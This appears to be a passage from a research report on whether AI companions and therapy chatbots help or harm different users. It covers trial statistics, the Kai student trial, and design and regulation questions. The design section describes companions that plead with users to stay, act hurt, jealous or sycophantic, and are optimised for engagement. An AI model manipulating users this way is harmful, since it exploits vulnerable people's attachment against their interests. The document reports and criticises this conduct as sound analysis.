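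One way to check is to test whether a trait interacts with the assigned treatment. Before collecting data, researchers would register the outcome (such as loneliness after four weeks), the trait (such as attachment anxiety, measured before assignment) and the expected sign of b₃. They would then estimate the treatment effect at low and high levels of the trait. To claim a crossover interaction, they would need convincing evidence of benefit at one level and harm at another.

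Registering the plan matters because trials record many participant characteristics that a researcher could test as moderators. Guingrich and Graziano recorded 29 on the first day. If none of them moderated the effect and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%, assuming the tests were independent. A researcher looking for users whom Replika harms would therefore probably find some even if there were none.

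The other check doesn't require knowing which trait matters. If a companion shifts everyone's well-being by the same amount, the average moves but scores remain just as spread out as in the control group. If it affects people differently, the spread usually changes. Let Y₀ be a person's well-being without the companion and E its effect on that person. Then:

variance with companion = var(Y₀) + var(E) + 2 cov(Y₀, E)

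The last term depends on who benefits. If people who are already doing well gain more (amplification), the covariance is positive and scores spread out. If they gain less (compensation), the covariance is negative and scores may bunch together. A negative last term can also cancel var(E) exactly, so equal spread doesn't prove that everyone responded alike.

This check also cannot show whether a companion harms anyone. If every user gained another five points, the average would rise but the spread would not change. This is why the two amplification patterns in Leila and Jonas's table have the same spread, although Jonas gains in one and loses in the other. A ceiling on the scale can also reduce the spread, because people who already score near the maximum have little room to improve.

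The spread of outcomes is also an insensitive measure. Suppose a companion helps half its users by 0.2 standard deviations and harms the other half by 0.2, regardless of how they were doing before. The standard deviation would rise only from 1 to about 1.02, and a trial would need roughly 41,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If researchers knew which trait separated the two halves and tested it directly, they would need fewer than 800.

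### How many people a trial needs

Detecting a moderator usually requires a large trial, even when researchers measure the right trait. Suppose a trial splits N people equally between a companion and a control activity, and well-being has a standard deviation of 1. Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of its average is 2/N. The estimated effect of the companion is the difference between the two averages, which has a variance of 4/N and a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2/√N.

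Suppose half of each group is anxious and half is secure, which gives four subgroups of N/4 people. The variance of each subgroup's average is 4/N. To see whether the effect differs, we subtract the companion's effect on secure people from its effect on anxious people. This uses all four averages, so their variances add up to 16/N and the standard error is 4/√N.

The standard error for the difference between subgroups is therefore twice as large as the one for the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a subgroup difference as large as the average effect requires four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size requires sixteen times as many.

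Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an average effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how many people must complete a trial for an 80% chance of detecting various effects at the 5% level. (The effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error.)

| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.3 | 350 |
| Effects of 0.45 and 0.15 in two equal subgroups (difference 0.3) | 1,400 |
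| Effects of 0.375 and 0.225 in two equal subgroups (difference 0.15) | 5,600 |
| Gain of 0.3 in one half, loss of 0.3 in the other | 350 |
| Gain of 0.3 in nine-tenths, loss of 0.3 in one-tenth | 970 |

The fourth row is more encouraging than the second and third. When the two halves have equal and opposite effects, the difference between them is twice the size of either effect, which makes up for the doubled standard error. A trial large enough to detect an average effect of a given size can therefore also detect opposite effects of that size in the two halves, provided the researchers measured the right trait. The last row is closer to what many people fear, that companions harm a vulnerable minority. Detecting this takes nearly three times as many people, because the small subgroup makes the estimate less precise.

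These figures are for detecting the interaction. Showing separately that the minority was harmed takes even more people. In the last example, only 97 of the 970 participants belong to the minority. Showing harm would take about 350 of them, and so a trial of about 3,500 people. Researchers could make the trial much cheaper by recruiting the minority more heavily.

Researchers can also manage with fewer participants if they use the full range of trait scores instead of dividing people at the median. If a trait follows a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with it, dividing at the median loses as much information as dropping about a third of the sample. Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after it also reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that were there from the start.

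By the same calculation, the Replika trial had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or a difference of 0.90 between two equal subgroups. Its null result is compatible with companions having a meaningful effect on loneliness in either direction. The other trials were more precise. Judging from the published uncertainty, Zhao and colleagues could have detected an average effect on loneliness of about 0.13 and a subgroup difference of 0.25. (They found an average effect of 0.10, and when a significant result falls below what a trial could reliably detect, it is more likely to be an overestimate.)

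In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the corresponding figures for emotional health are about 0.07 and 0.14. They measured loneliness, depression and social connections before the conversations began, so they could test, without recruiting anyone new, whether a relationship-seeking chatbot helps people at one end of these scales and harms people at the other. A null result would be informative because the trial was large enough to detect even a small reversal, but it would apply to a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, not to a chatbot compared with none.

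### The closest result to a crossover

None of these trials shows a crossover interaction, in which a chatbot helps some users and harms others. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't show one either, and the strength of people's social networks did not change the effects on its main outcomes. Apart from the trial of a therapy chatbot with 977 students, which tested attachment, none of the trials reports testing whether attachment style or self-regulation changed the effect of having a chatbot.

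The closest result is the second moderator in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (an interaction of −0.109, p = 0.02). If account length is measured in standard deviations from the average, A, the effect of giving up AI is:

effect on loneliness = −0.099 − 0.109A

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.21 standard deviations for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, but had almost no effect (+0.01) for people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. The effect changes sign at 0.9 standard deviations below the average account age, and many users have accounts newer than that. Taken at face value, the formula implies that new users would become lonelier without AI, so ChatGPT would be good for them and bad for long-standing users.

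But the crossing point is very uncertain. Widaman and colleagues recommend checking whether the crossing point's whole confidence interval lies within the observed range. A rough calculation that treats the two coefficients as independent gives an interval from about 0.1 to 6 standard deviations below average. No real account could be six standard deviations newer than average, so the data are also compatible with no reversal among actual users. Even at two standard deviations below average, the estimated increase in loneliness (0.12) could easily be due to chance.

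Knowing how long people have had an account also does little to explain why the effect differs. The trial randomly assigned people to give up AI, so it can estimate the effect of doing so among both old and new users, but it did not randomise when they opened their accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so more changes when they stop. But people who signed up in 2023 may also differ from newer users in age, job or enthusiasm for technology, and any of these could be the moderator. To separate these explanations, researchers could give new users access to an assistant and then randomly assign some to stop after a month and others after a year.

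All these trials are also short compared with the time a friendship takes to fade. The surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Folk and Dunn lasted a year, but neither team assigned anyone to use a chatbot. In three weeks, Jonas could miss three Sunday calls and his friends might not yet have noticed.

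## Therapy chatbots and the users who gained most

In a trial of a therapy chatbot called Kai, lonely and insecurely attached people gained the most. They are often the users who most worry researchers studying AI companions. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) had predicted this result in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, and it is the strongest evidence so far for the compensation hypothesis.

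### The Kai trial

Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Users can write to it about anything at any hour, and it remembers earlier conversations. It also leads exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, and from several related therapies. It sends a supportive prompt in the morning and asks users in the evening to review how they coped that day. Software scans messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flagged ones and can contact the user.

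The researchers recruited 977 university students in Israel who were distressed and wanted support. They randomly assigned 329 to use Kai for 12 weeks, 324 to group therapy and 324 to a waitlist. Group therapy was a weekly 90-minute session with a clinical psychologist and about 20 students. Students on the waitlist could choose one of the two treatments only after the final survey, three months after the 12 weeks ended.

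The table shows average scores at the start and after 12 weeks. Higher scores are worse for anxiety and depression, and better for well-being. (Anxiety here means symptoms such as constant worry, not attachment anxiety.)

| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
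| Well-being (0 to 100) | 54.9 → 61.4 | 52.4 → 53.1 | 53.0 → 50.4 |

Compared with the waitlist, Kai lowered anxiety by 2.08 points and depression by 1.91, and raised well-being by 8.92. It also did better than group therapy on anxiety and well-being, but not clearly on depression. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Three months later, the advantages over the waitlist remained among the 64% of students who answered again.

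### A waitlist that got worse

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai users and rose by 1.16 points on the waitlist, so less than half of the difference between the groups came from students getting better. Kai may therefore have protected students from getting worse more than it relieved the anxiety they already had. Protection is a benefit, but its size depends on what people need protection from, so a trial in a calmer period might find a different effect.

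In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani points out that the trial took place during prolonged stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. If 20 students share a 90-minute session equally, each gets four and a half minutes. Too little support during a stressful time could explain why anxiety rose as much in group therapy as on the waitlist. For anxiety, then, Kai outperformed a treatment that worked no better than waiting.

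The waitlist was also unusual in that only 8 of the 110 students who started above the usual cut-off for clinical anxiety were below it 12 weeks later. More would normally drop below it without treatment, because some people who score high are having a bad week. For post-traumatic stress, 25 of the 46 waitlisted students above the cut-off dropped below it. Students who had asked for help may also have rated themselves as more anxious because they were disappointed at being told to wait.

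A smaller British trial shows how much the comparison group matters. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that 76 patients waiting for therapy in London were randomly assigned to a chatbot called Wysa or to a control group. Depression scores changed by about the same amount in both groups, 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was small and the researchers lost track of 30 patients, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

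### Who gained most from Kai

Before the trial, students completed questionnaires about loneliness, support from friends and family, and attachment, including a short form of the ECR-R. The table shows Kai's effect on anxiety symptoms at low and high levels of each trait. Negative numbers are improvements. The last two columns assume "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, the usual convention.

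| Trait | Effect at low level | Effect at high level | Change in effect per standard deviation | Effect reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −1.14 | −2.92 | −0.89 | 2.3 below average |
| Attachment anxiety | −1.55 | −2.60 | −0.53 | 4.0 below average |
| Attachment avoidance | −1.99 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 10.5 below average |
| Social support | −2.65 | −2.11 | +0.27 | 8.8 above average |

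Someone like Ines, who has high attachment anxiety, would gain about a point more from Kai than someone with low attachment anxiety. Marek's high avoidance would be worth less than half a point. (The confidence interval published for low avoidance, −2.26 to −1.26, doesn't fit the estimate of −1.99, since its centre is −1.76. Kai reduces anxiety on either figure.)

Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted that lonelier, less supported and less secure students would benefit more, particularly in anxiety. The prediction is in the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025). They registered the trial about a month after they began collecting data, but before any student could have completed the 12 weeks.

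The study tested four traits against five outcomes, for a total of 20 tests. If no trait made any difference, about one test would still be expected to come out significant, but six did. The results for loneliness with anxiety and with depression remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests. The result for attachment anxiety (p = 0.004) narrowly misses the corrected threshold, and the one for avoidance (p = 0.04) misses it by a wide margin. The evidence is therefore good for loneliness, fairly good for attachment anxiety and weak for avoidance.

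It is also hard to tell which characteristic matters, because the researchers tested each trait separately and the traits overlap. Lonely and insecurely attached students also had worse mental health at the start. If Kai helps most when symptoms are severe, loneliness could appear to change its effect without actually doing so. Researchers could check this by testing whether Kai's effect still varies with loneliness once they also allow it to vary with initial anxiety.

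### The crossing point

The figures for loneliness give the effect of Kai on a student whose loneliness is z standard deviations from the average. The effect at average loneliness is halfway between −1.14 and −2.92, which is −2.03, and half the distance between them is 0.89:

effect on anxiety = −2.03 − 0.89z

The halfway value is close to the trial's overall effect of −2.08, so the assumption about "low" and "high" seems reasonable.

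The effect reaches zero at a loneliness score 2.3 standard deviations below the mean (z = −2.3). If loneliness followed a bell curve, only about 1% of students would score lower. There may not be any, because this loneliness questionnaire normally runs from 3 to 9, and judging by the published coefficients, that range covers only about three standard deviations. Loneliness therefore changes how much students benefit, but for nearly all of the sample it doesn't turn benefit into harm.

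A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the crossing point of 3.8 to 1.6 standard deviations below average. By the standard Widaman and colleagues propose, this is not evidence of a reversal, although the least lonely students may have gained very little.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding people whom a chatbot harms, because everyone in it was distressed and wanted help. Someone like Leila, who is secure, well connected and not especially anxious, would not have qualified. She has less to gain from Kai, and it could displace more evenings with friends.

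The group therapy results look more like a crossover. On average, group therapy had no effect on anxiety compared with the waitlist, but lonelier students did better with it than less lonely ones. Because b₁ in the moderation equation is about zero and b₃ is not, the effect must change sign near average loneliness. Taken literally, group therapy made the lonelier half of students less anxious than they would have been on the waitlist, and the other half more anxious. Shoshani and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and a convincing crossover would need separate evidence that group therapy helped the loneliest students and harmed the least lonely.

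Lonely students did relatively well in both treatments, perhaps partly because those on the waitlist became especially anxious without support, so that any regular support made a large difference. But for well-being, lonely students gained more than others from Kai (9.4 points versus 4.9) and less than others from group therapy, and the waitlist can't explain both results. Lonely students may get less than sociable ones out of a room of 20 strangers, which a chatbot doesn't require them to join.

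Attachment style did not significantly change the effect of group therapy, although the researchers had suggested that secure people might benefit more from treatment by humans.

### Did lonely students gain because they wrote more?

The loneliest students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely. Those at least one standard deviation above the average in loneliness wrote about 2,490 words a week and spent 124 minutes with it, while those at least one standard deviation below wrote about 1,220 words and spent 61 minutes.

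Shoshani and colleagues suggest that more vulnerable students gained more because they sent more messages. They combined loneliness, low support, attachment anxiety and avoidance into a single measure of vulnerability. Among Kai users, more vulnerable students sent more messages (a standardised coefficient of 0.41), and students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety (−0.44). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of −0.18, most of the total link of −0.22 between vulnerability and change in anxiety. The remaining direct link was close to zero.

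The researchers had registered the prediction that students who used Kai more would improve more, but they added this analysis afterwards and advise caution about it. It is much weaker evidence than the results on who gained most, because the number of messages students sent was not randomly assigned. The results on who gained most compare lonely students who were randomly assigned to either Kai or the waitlist.

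Sending messages might have reduced anxiety, for example because students practised the exercises more often. But students who were improving for other reasons may also have kept writing while those who were getting worse gave up; only 61% were still active by the last week. Or the students who kept going may have been more organised or hopeful people who would have done better with any treatment.

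The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in the 1970s, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Among men who received a placebo, about 15% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who didn't. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took most of them must have differed from the others in other ways.

The Kai results allow a rough check. Students who sent 149 more messages (one standard deviation) ended up about 1.7 points less anxious, after adjustment for their initial anxiety and vulnerability. The average user sent 221 messages and improved by 0.91 points. If the link is a straight line, a user who sent none would have become about 1.6 points more anxious:

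−0.91 + 1.7 × 221/149 ≈ +1.6

If messages produced the whole benefit, this user should have done about as well as the waitlist, where anxiety rose by 1.2 points. The two figures are close, so messages could account for all of it. But they would also be close if everyone got the full benefit from a week or two of using Kai, and students having a bad term then stopped writing.

In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials among students, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that engagement explains improvement unless researchers have planned a test of it. Such a test could randomly assign users to get frequent reminders or none. If the reminders led people to write more and also reduced their anxiety, the case that writing messages helps would be much stronger, provided the reminders weren't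 themselves comforting.

### Missing answers and competing interests

The researchers excluded 33 applicants for reasons such as having severe psychiatric disorders or already being in therapy. They also barred people with current psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, so the trial provides no evidence about the people who might be most at risk from a chatbot that reinforces delusions or despair.

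The published number of students in each group is the same after 12 weeks as at the start (329, 324 and 324), even though many had stopped using Kai by then. Either everyone answered, perhaps because they received course credit, or the researchers filled in missing answers. The article doesn't explain which happened. The trial's protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), called for multiple imputation, which replaces each missing answer with several plausible values based on the person's other answers. This works well if those other answers capture how people who leave differ from people who stay, but not if students stopped answering because they suddenly felt worse. At the three-month follow-up, about 35% of each group were missing.

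*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, an earlier article by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, seems to report the same trial with 18 more students, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate successes for Kai. It analysed 995 students and found a difference in anxiety of 2.15 points between Kai and the waitlist, compared with 2.08 in the later article. Leaving out the 18 students made little difference to the average.

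The researchers registered substance use as a primary outcome and predicted that Kai would reduce it. They also predicted that students who had been through more negative life events and political stress would benefit more. The later article's main results don't include findings for either prediction, which makes it harder to judge how many of the researchers' predictions came true.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot, according to HCPLive. The trial had some protection against bias, because a research assistant with no ties to the company carried out the random assignment and the analysts didn't know which group was which. But the students knew which group they were in, and they rated their own symptoms. Someone who has used a friendly chatbot for three months may give more hopeful answers than someone still waiting for help.

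The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla told The Washington Times (2026) that it wasn't clear whether the students actually felt less anxious or depressed, despite the better scores. Kai users' anxiety fell by less than one point on a 21-point scale. But of the 92 Kai users who started above the cut-off for clinical anxiety, 52 were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 8 of 110 on the waitlist. A student can cross the cut-off by improving a single point, but this is true in both groups.

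### Other therapy chatbots

Other trials also find that therapy chatbots help on average, though not consistently. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes a trial in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more in people who used Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, than in people on a waitlist. Users spent about six hours with it on average.

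*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate benefit for depression in ten combined trials, but almost no effect on anxiety in eight (−0.03 standard deviations). In the Kai trial, anxiety was the symptom with the largest effect. The difference may come from Kai itself, the stressful period or the unusual waitlist. Until there is another trial of Kai elsewhere, it is risky to assume that other products will relieve lonely people's anxiety to the same extent.

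Researchers have rarely asked which users benefit. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 trials with adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety and found average improvements of 0.55 standard deviations in depression and 0.26 in anxiety. The prediction interval for anxiety, which estimates where the average effect in a new trial might fall, ran from an improvement of 0.67 to a worsening of 0.15, so a new trial could plausibly find no benefit.

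Gong and colleagues looked for reasons some trials had larger effects than others. The effect on anxiety varied with the proportion of women in a trial and with whether participants had other symptoms or illnesses. They did not test attachment style or loneliness as possible reasons.

Comparisons between trials are also a poor guide to which individuals benefit. If trials with more women find larger effects, women may respond better to chatbots, or those trials may have used a better chatbot that helped men just as much. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare men and women within the same trial. The same is true of securely and insecurely attached people.

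Few trials are large enough to show which users gain most from a therapy chatbot. *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether financial stress changed a chatbot's effect on 100 Chinese students. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between two equal subgroups only if the difference is at least 1.1 standard deviations. For comparison, Kai's average effect on anxiety was about 0.4 standard deviations.

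*Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes* (Chiauzzi, Williams and colleagues, 2024) looked for the users of a chatbot called Woebot who improved most. Studies of this kind can identify who is likely to feel better after using a chatbot, but they can't show whose improvement the chatbot caused unless they include comparable people who didn't use it.

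### Attachment and human psychotherapy

Research on human therapists seems at first to contradict the Kai trial, whose results look like compensation. In 2018 the psychologist Kenneth Levy and his colleagues combined 36 studies of psychotherapy with more than 3,000 patients. They found that patients who were securely attached when therapy began had better outcomes than those who were insecurely attached, which looks like amplification.

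But Levy's group asked whether attachment style predicts how patients fare in therapy, whereas Shoshani and colleagues asked whether it changes how much difference the treatment makes. Suppose that without therapy a secure patient would score 8 for depression and an insecure patient 14. Therapy lowers the secure patient's score by 2 points, to 6, and the insecure patient's by 4, to 10. The secure patient has the better outcome, but the insecure patient has gained twice as much.

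If everyone in a study receives therapy, researchers can't see how the participants would have done without it. The MIT and OpenAI trial had the same problem because every participant had a chatbot.

Human and AI therapy may still differ for insecurely attached patients, who may take months to trust a human therapist or stop attending after a disagreement. Marek might cancel his third appointment because the second became too personal, but with Kai he could answer the questions about sleep and ignore the one about his father. Levy's group also found preliminary signs that insecure patients do better in therapies that focus on close relationships, so the type of treatment may matter as much as whether a person or a chatbot delivers it.

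### Why heavy use goes with gains here and harm elsewhere

Among students who used Kai, heavier users improved more, whereas Fang and colleagues found that heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent. Neither study randomly assigned people to heavy use, so the kinds of people who choose heavy use could explain both links.

Heavy use also meant different things in the two studies. The researchers encouraged students to use Kai at least three times a week, so frequent use was partly a sign of following the treatment. The loneliest students averaged about 18 minutes a day. In the ChatGPT trial, the minimum was five minutes a day, and people who used it for much longer did so for their own reasons, which may have included having nobody else to talk to.

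Another possible explanation is the structure of Kai's exercises, which give users something to do after they close the app. Some also encourage users to think about the people in their lives. In Wang's experiment in Guangzhou, people felt less need for AI after using a companion that coached them than after using one that only reassured them. If Kai helps Ines question her fears about Tom, an hour with it could be more useful to her than an hour of reassurance that she is lovable.

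But Kai also has many features of a companion. It is warm and always available, remembers its users, and sometimes contacts them first. The registry lists it as an "AI companion". The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show that the exercises caused the gains.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of structure more directly by combining two student trials that compared MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people solve a problem, with ELIZA, a much simpler conversational program. MYLO was no better for depression or anxiety, and if anything slightly worse. The estimates are so imprecise that a large advantage for either program remains possible. Both programs are also older than today's language models.

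Clinical oversight is less likely to explain the average gains. Clinicians reviewed only high-risk or flagged conversations, so most students probably improved without their help. Oversight could matter a great deal in rare emergencies, but these would barely affect the average anxiety score of 329 people.

The studies also measured different outcomes, so their results may not conflict. Shoshani and colleagues measured loneliness to see who would benefit, but it wasn't an outcome they hoped to improve. Time with other people and emotional dependence weren't either, though the ChatGPT trial measured both. A lonely student could finish 12 weeks with Kai feeling calmer but just as lonely, and find it hard to stop using it. That student would count as a success in the first trial and a cause for concern in the second.

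About 76% of the students said they would like to keep using Kai after the trial, which may mean that some wanted to rely on it for longer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This may be because they felt better and no longer needed it. But if some still needed a therapist, Kai could have replaced human help even as their anxiety scores improved.

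## Product design and regulation when users differ in risk

Companies and lawmakers have to decide how an AI companion should behave before researchers know which users it helps or harms. A company can test a change on thousands of users within weeks, but if it looks only at the average effect, it may keep a change that makes a minority worse off.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose a companion has 1,000 users. Of these, 950 chat for 20 minutes a day. The other 50, who struggle to stop, chat for four hours a day. Those 50 are 5% of users but account for 39% of the total chat time.

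The company tries a new farewell in which the companion asks the user to stay. Most users find it irritating and chat for one minute less each day, but the 50 chat for 30 minutes more. Total use rises from 31,000 minutes a day to 31,550. A company that measures success by time spent would keep the new farewell, although 95% of its users now use the product less.

The average score in a well-being survey could also hide the problem, because a small gain for each of the 950 could outweigh a large loss for each of the 50.

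It isn't clear how much of a real companion's use comes from people who can't limit it. Suh and colleagues found only a partial overlap between frequent and problematic use, so many heavy users may be in control of their use. Companies have the records that could help settle this. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, describes a September 2026 report from a Stanford workshop, which calls for closer partnerships between companies and academic researchers for this reason. (Anthropic co-organised the workshop, and staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended.)

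Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also propose that a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, the pleading farewell could harm Jonas even if having the companion is better for him than having none. The comparison between designs is also easier to test, because a company can randomly assign users to two versions of the same product.

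### Features that affect some users more than others

The manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit might keep Ines chatting because they reassure her, and Jonas because they arrive just as he has managed to say goodnight. Knox and colleagues cite reports from Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Some companions make these feelings worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

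Knox and colleagues list high attachment anxiety among the harmful traits that a companion itself can have. Such a companion writes as if it fears being left, and a jealous one might discourage its user from seeing friends. It can have these effects without feeling anything. Ines knows that fear well and might stay up to soothe it, whereas Marek, who finds other people's needs tiring, would probably delete the app. If many users reacted this way, those who stayed would be more anxious on average than those who started, even if the companion had made nobody anxious. Someone surveying only current users could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the companion.

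A relationship with a companion can also continue indefinitely, whereas a course of therapy has a last session and friends move away. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. The user had read that deleting an account erases the companion and wanted to be sure it could go on alone.

Designers could write better endings for AI companions. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died when neglected, which upset children, but some that had been well cared for grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this might make it easier for people to leave a companion, though they present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

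Some relationships end because the company changes the product. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, April 2026), an analysis of companion regulation, reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional after several suicides and episodes of psychosis that allegedly involved it. Users protested, and some reported a sense of loss. OpenAI then restored the more intimate features and strengthened its safeguards. Replika had a similar experience when it tried to reduce overdependence.

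The people who depend most on a companion are likely to lose the most when it changes, even if the company made the change to protect them. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, which companies have often failed to do.

Researchers could also learn from updates, because a company changes the companion for all users at once, whether or not they wanted to leave it. If researchers had measured users' attachment anxiety and self-regulation beforehand, they could find out who was still grieving a month later and who was better off.

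The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that features such as sycophancy or prolonging conversations cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing number of studies link chatbot use with such harm.

### Whom a safeguard should cover

A company can apply a safeguard to everyone, switch it on when a user's behaviour suggests trouble, or apply it to people whose traits suggest they are at risk.

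A ban on companions pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye can cover everyone without any data about users. Most people would lose almost nothing, since few open the app for those pleas. It is harder to set one rule for memory. A companion that remembers Marek's father might help Marek talk about him, but in the study by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made some models more agreeable. Turning memory off for everyone would protect some users but disadvantage others.

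Safeguards that apply to every user may also be too weak for the people who need them, because they have to be mild enough for everyone else to tolerate. One example is a notice that the chatbot isn't human. Fraser and colleagues think such notices are easy to add and worth having, but point out that people can respond emotionally to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human.

Safeguards triggered by behaviour interrupt fewer people. According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI's measures include moving users to a less emotive model when its software detects severe distress, and notifying parents when a child seems to be in acute distress. These measures require software to process private conversations, and detecting a gradual change requires weeks of records. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting distress reliably is the main difficulty.

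Such safeguards can also come too late. Jonas's messages may be cheerful, and he may have stopped calling his friends by the time his hours of use look alarming. The safeguards can even backfire. If Ines is upset about Tom and her companion suddenly turns formal, she may feel rejected a second time. Users who dislike being interrupted can learn to hide their distress.

Safeguards based on traits could begin before anything goes wrong, but the company would have to give users a questionnaire or infer their traits from their messages. Inference may be possible, since Wang and colleagues found that anxiously attached people word their messages to ChatGPT differently. But a difference in group averages isn't a good test for individuals, and a person's attachment style can change.

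A trait that predicts harm may also predict benefit. Lonely students gained most from Kai, so a rule that kept lonely people away from chatbots would have excluded them.

### A screening example

Suppose that 5% of a companion's 10,000 users are at risk of serious dependence, and the company has a test to identify them. The test flags 80% of the at-risk users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of the others (its specificity).

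| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not at risk | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 2,300 flagged users, or about 17%, are at risk. The test correctly classifies 80% of users in each group, but the group not at risk is 19 times as large as the at-risk group, so false flags outnumber correct ones.

Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flagged users who are actually at risk only from 17% to 21%. Raising specificity to 95% instead would increase it to 46%, because there would be far fewer false alarms. Rarer problems are much harder to screen for. If only 0.15% of users were at risk (OpenAI's weekly figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT), fewer than 1% of the users flagged with the same 80% accuracy would be at risk.

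A questionnaire about attachment anxiety would probably do worse than the invented test. If its scores have a correlation of 0.475 with problematic use, as in Heng and Zhang's survey, and both measures follow bell curves, flagging the most anxious fifth of users would catch about 56% of the 5% with the most problematic use. About 14% of the flagged users would be in that group. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Liu and colleagues found for dependence, flagging the same share of users would catch a third of the group, and only 8% of the flagged users would be in it.

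Whether a test like this is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a safeguard improves an at-risk user's well-being by B points and lowers anyone else's by C. The total effects are:

flagged users only: 400B − 1,900C

everyone: 500B − 9,500C

Applying the safeguard to flagged users does more good than harm if B is at least 4.75 times C. Applying it to everyone is better than applying it only to flagged users if B is more than 76 times C. Removing a pleading farewell does almost no harm to ordinary users, so that safeguard should apply to everyone. Making the chatbot colder leaves people who enjoy a warm one worse off, so it may be justified only for flagged users, or for nobody.

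This calculation leaves out the danger that a system able to detect attachment anxiety could also exploit it. A company that uses Ines's score to spare her the pleading farewell would also know from that score that the farewell is likely to work on her. The exploitation could happen without anyone intending it, because software that learns which message keeps each user in the app may learn to plead with anxious people without ever measuring attachment.

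A company could reduce this risk by keeping the scores away from the teams and software whose purpose is to increase use, and by letting outsiders verify that it does. Deleting the scores would be safer, but the company has to keep them if it bases a safeguard on a lasting trait.

### What New York and California require

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. As Fraser and colleagues explain, companies must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours. These rules cover adults as well as children.

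Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers a chatbot only if it simulates a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems that companies design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. Fraser and colleagues think this leaves it unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. The Stanford report, by contrast, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

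California's first law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires companies to have a suicide protocol for all users. Only if a reasonable person would be misled must they also give notice that the chatbot is artificial. Users the company knows are under 18 also get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and protection from sexual content.

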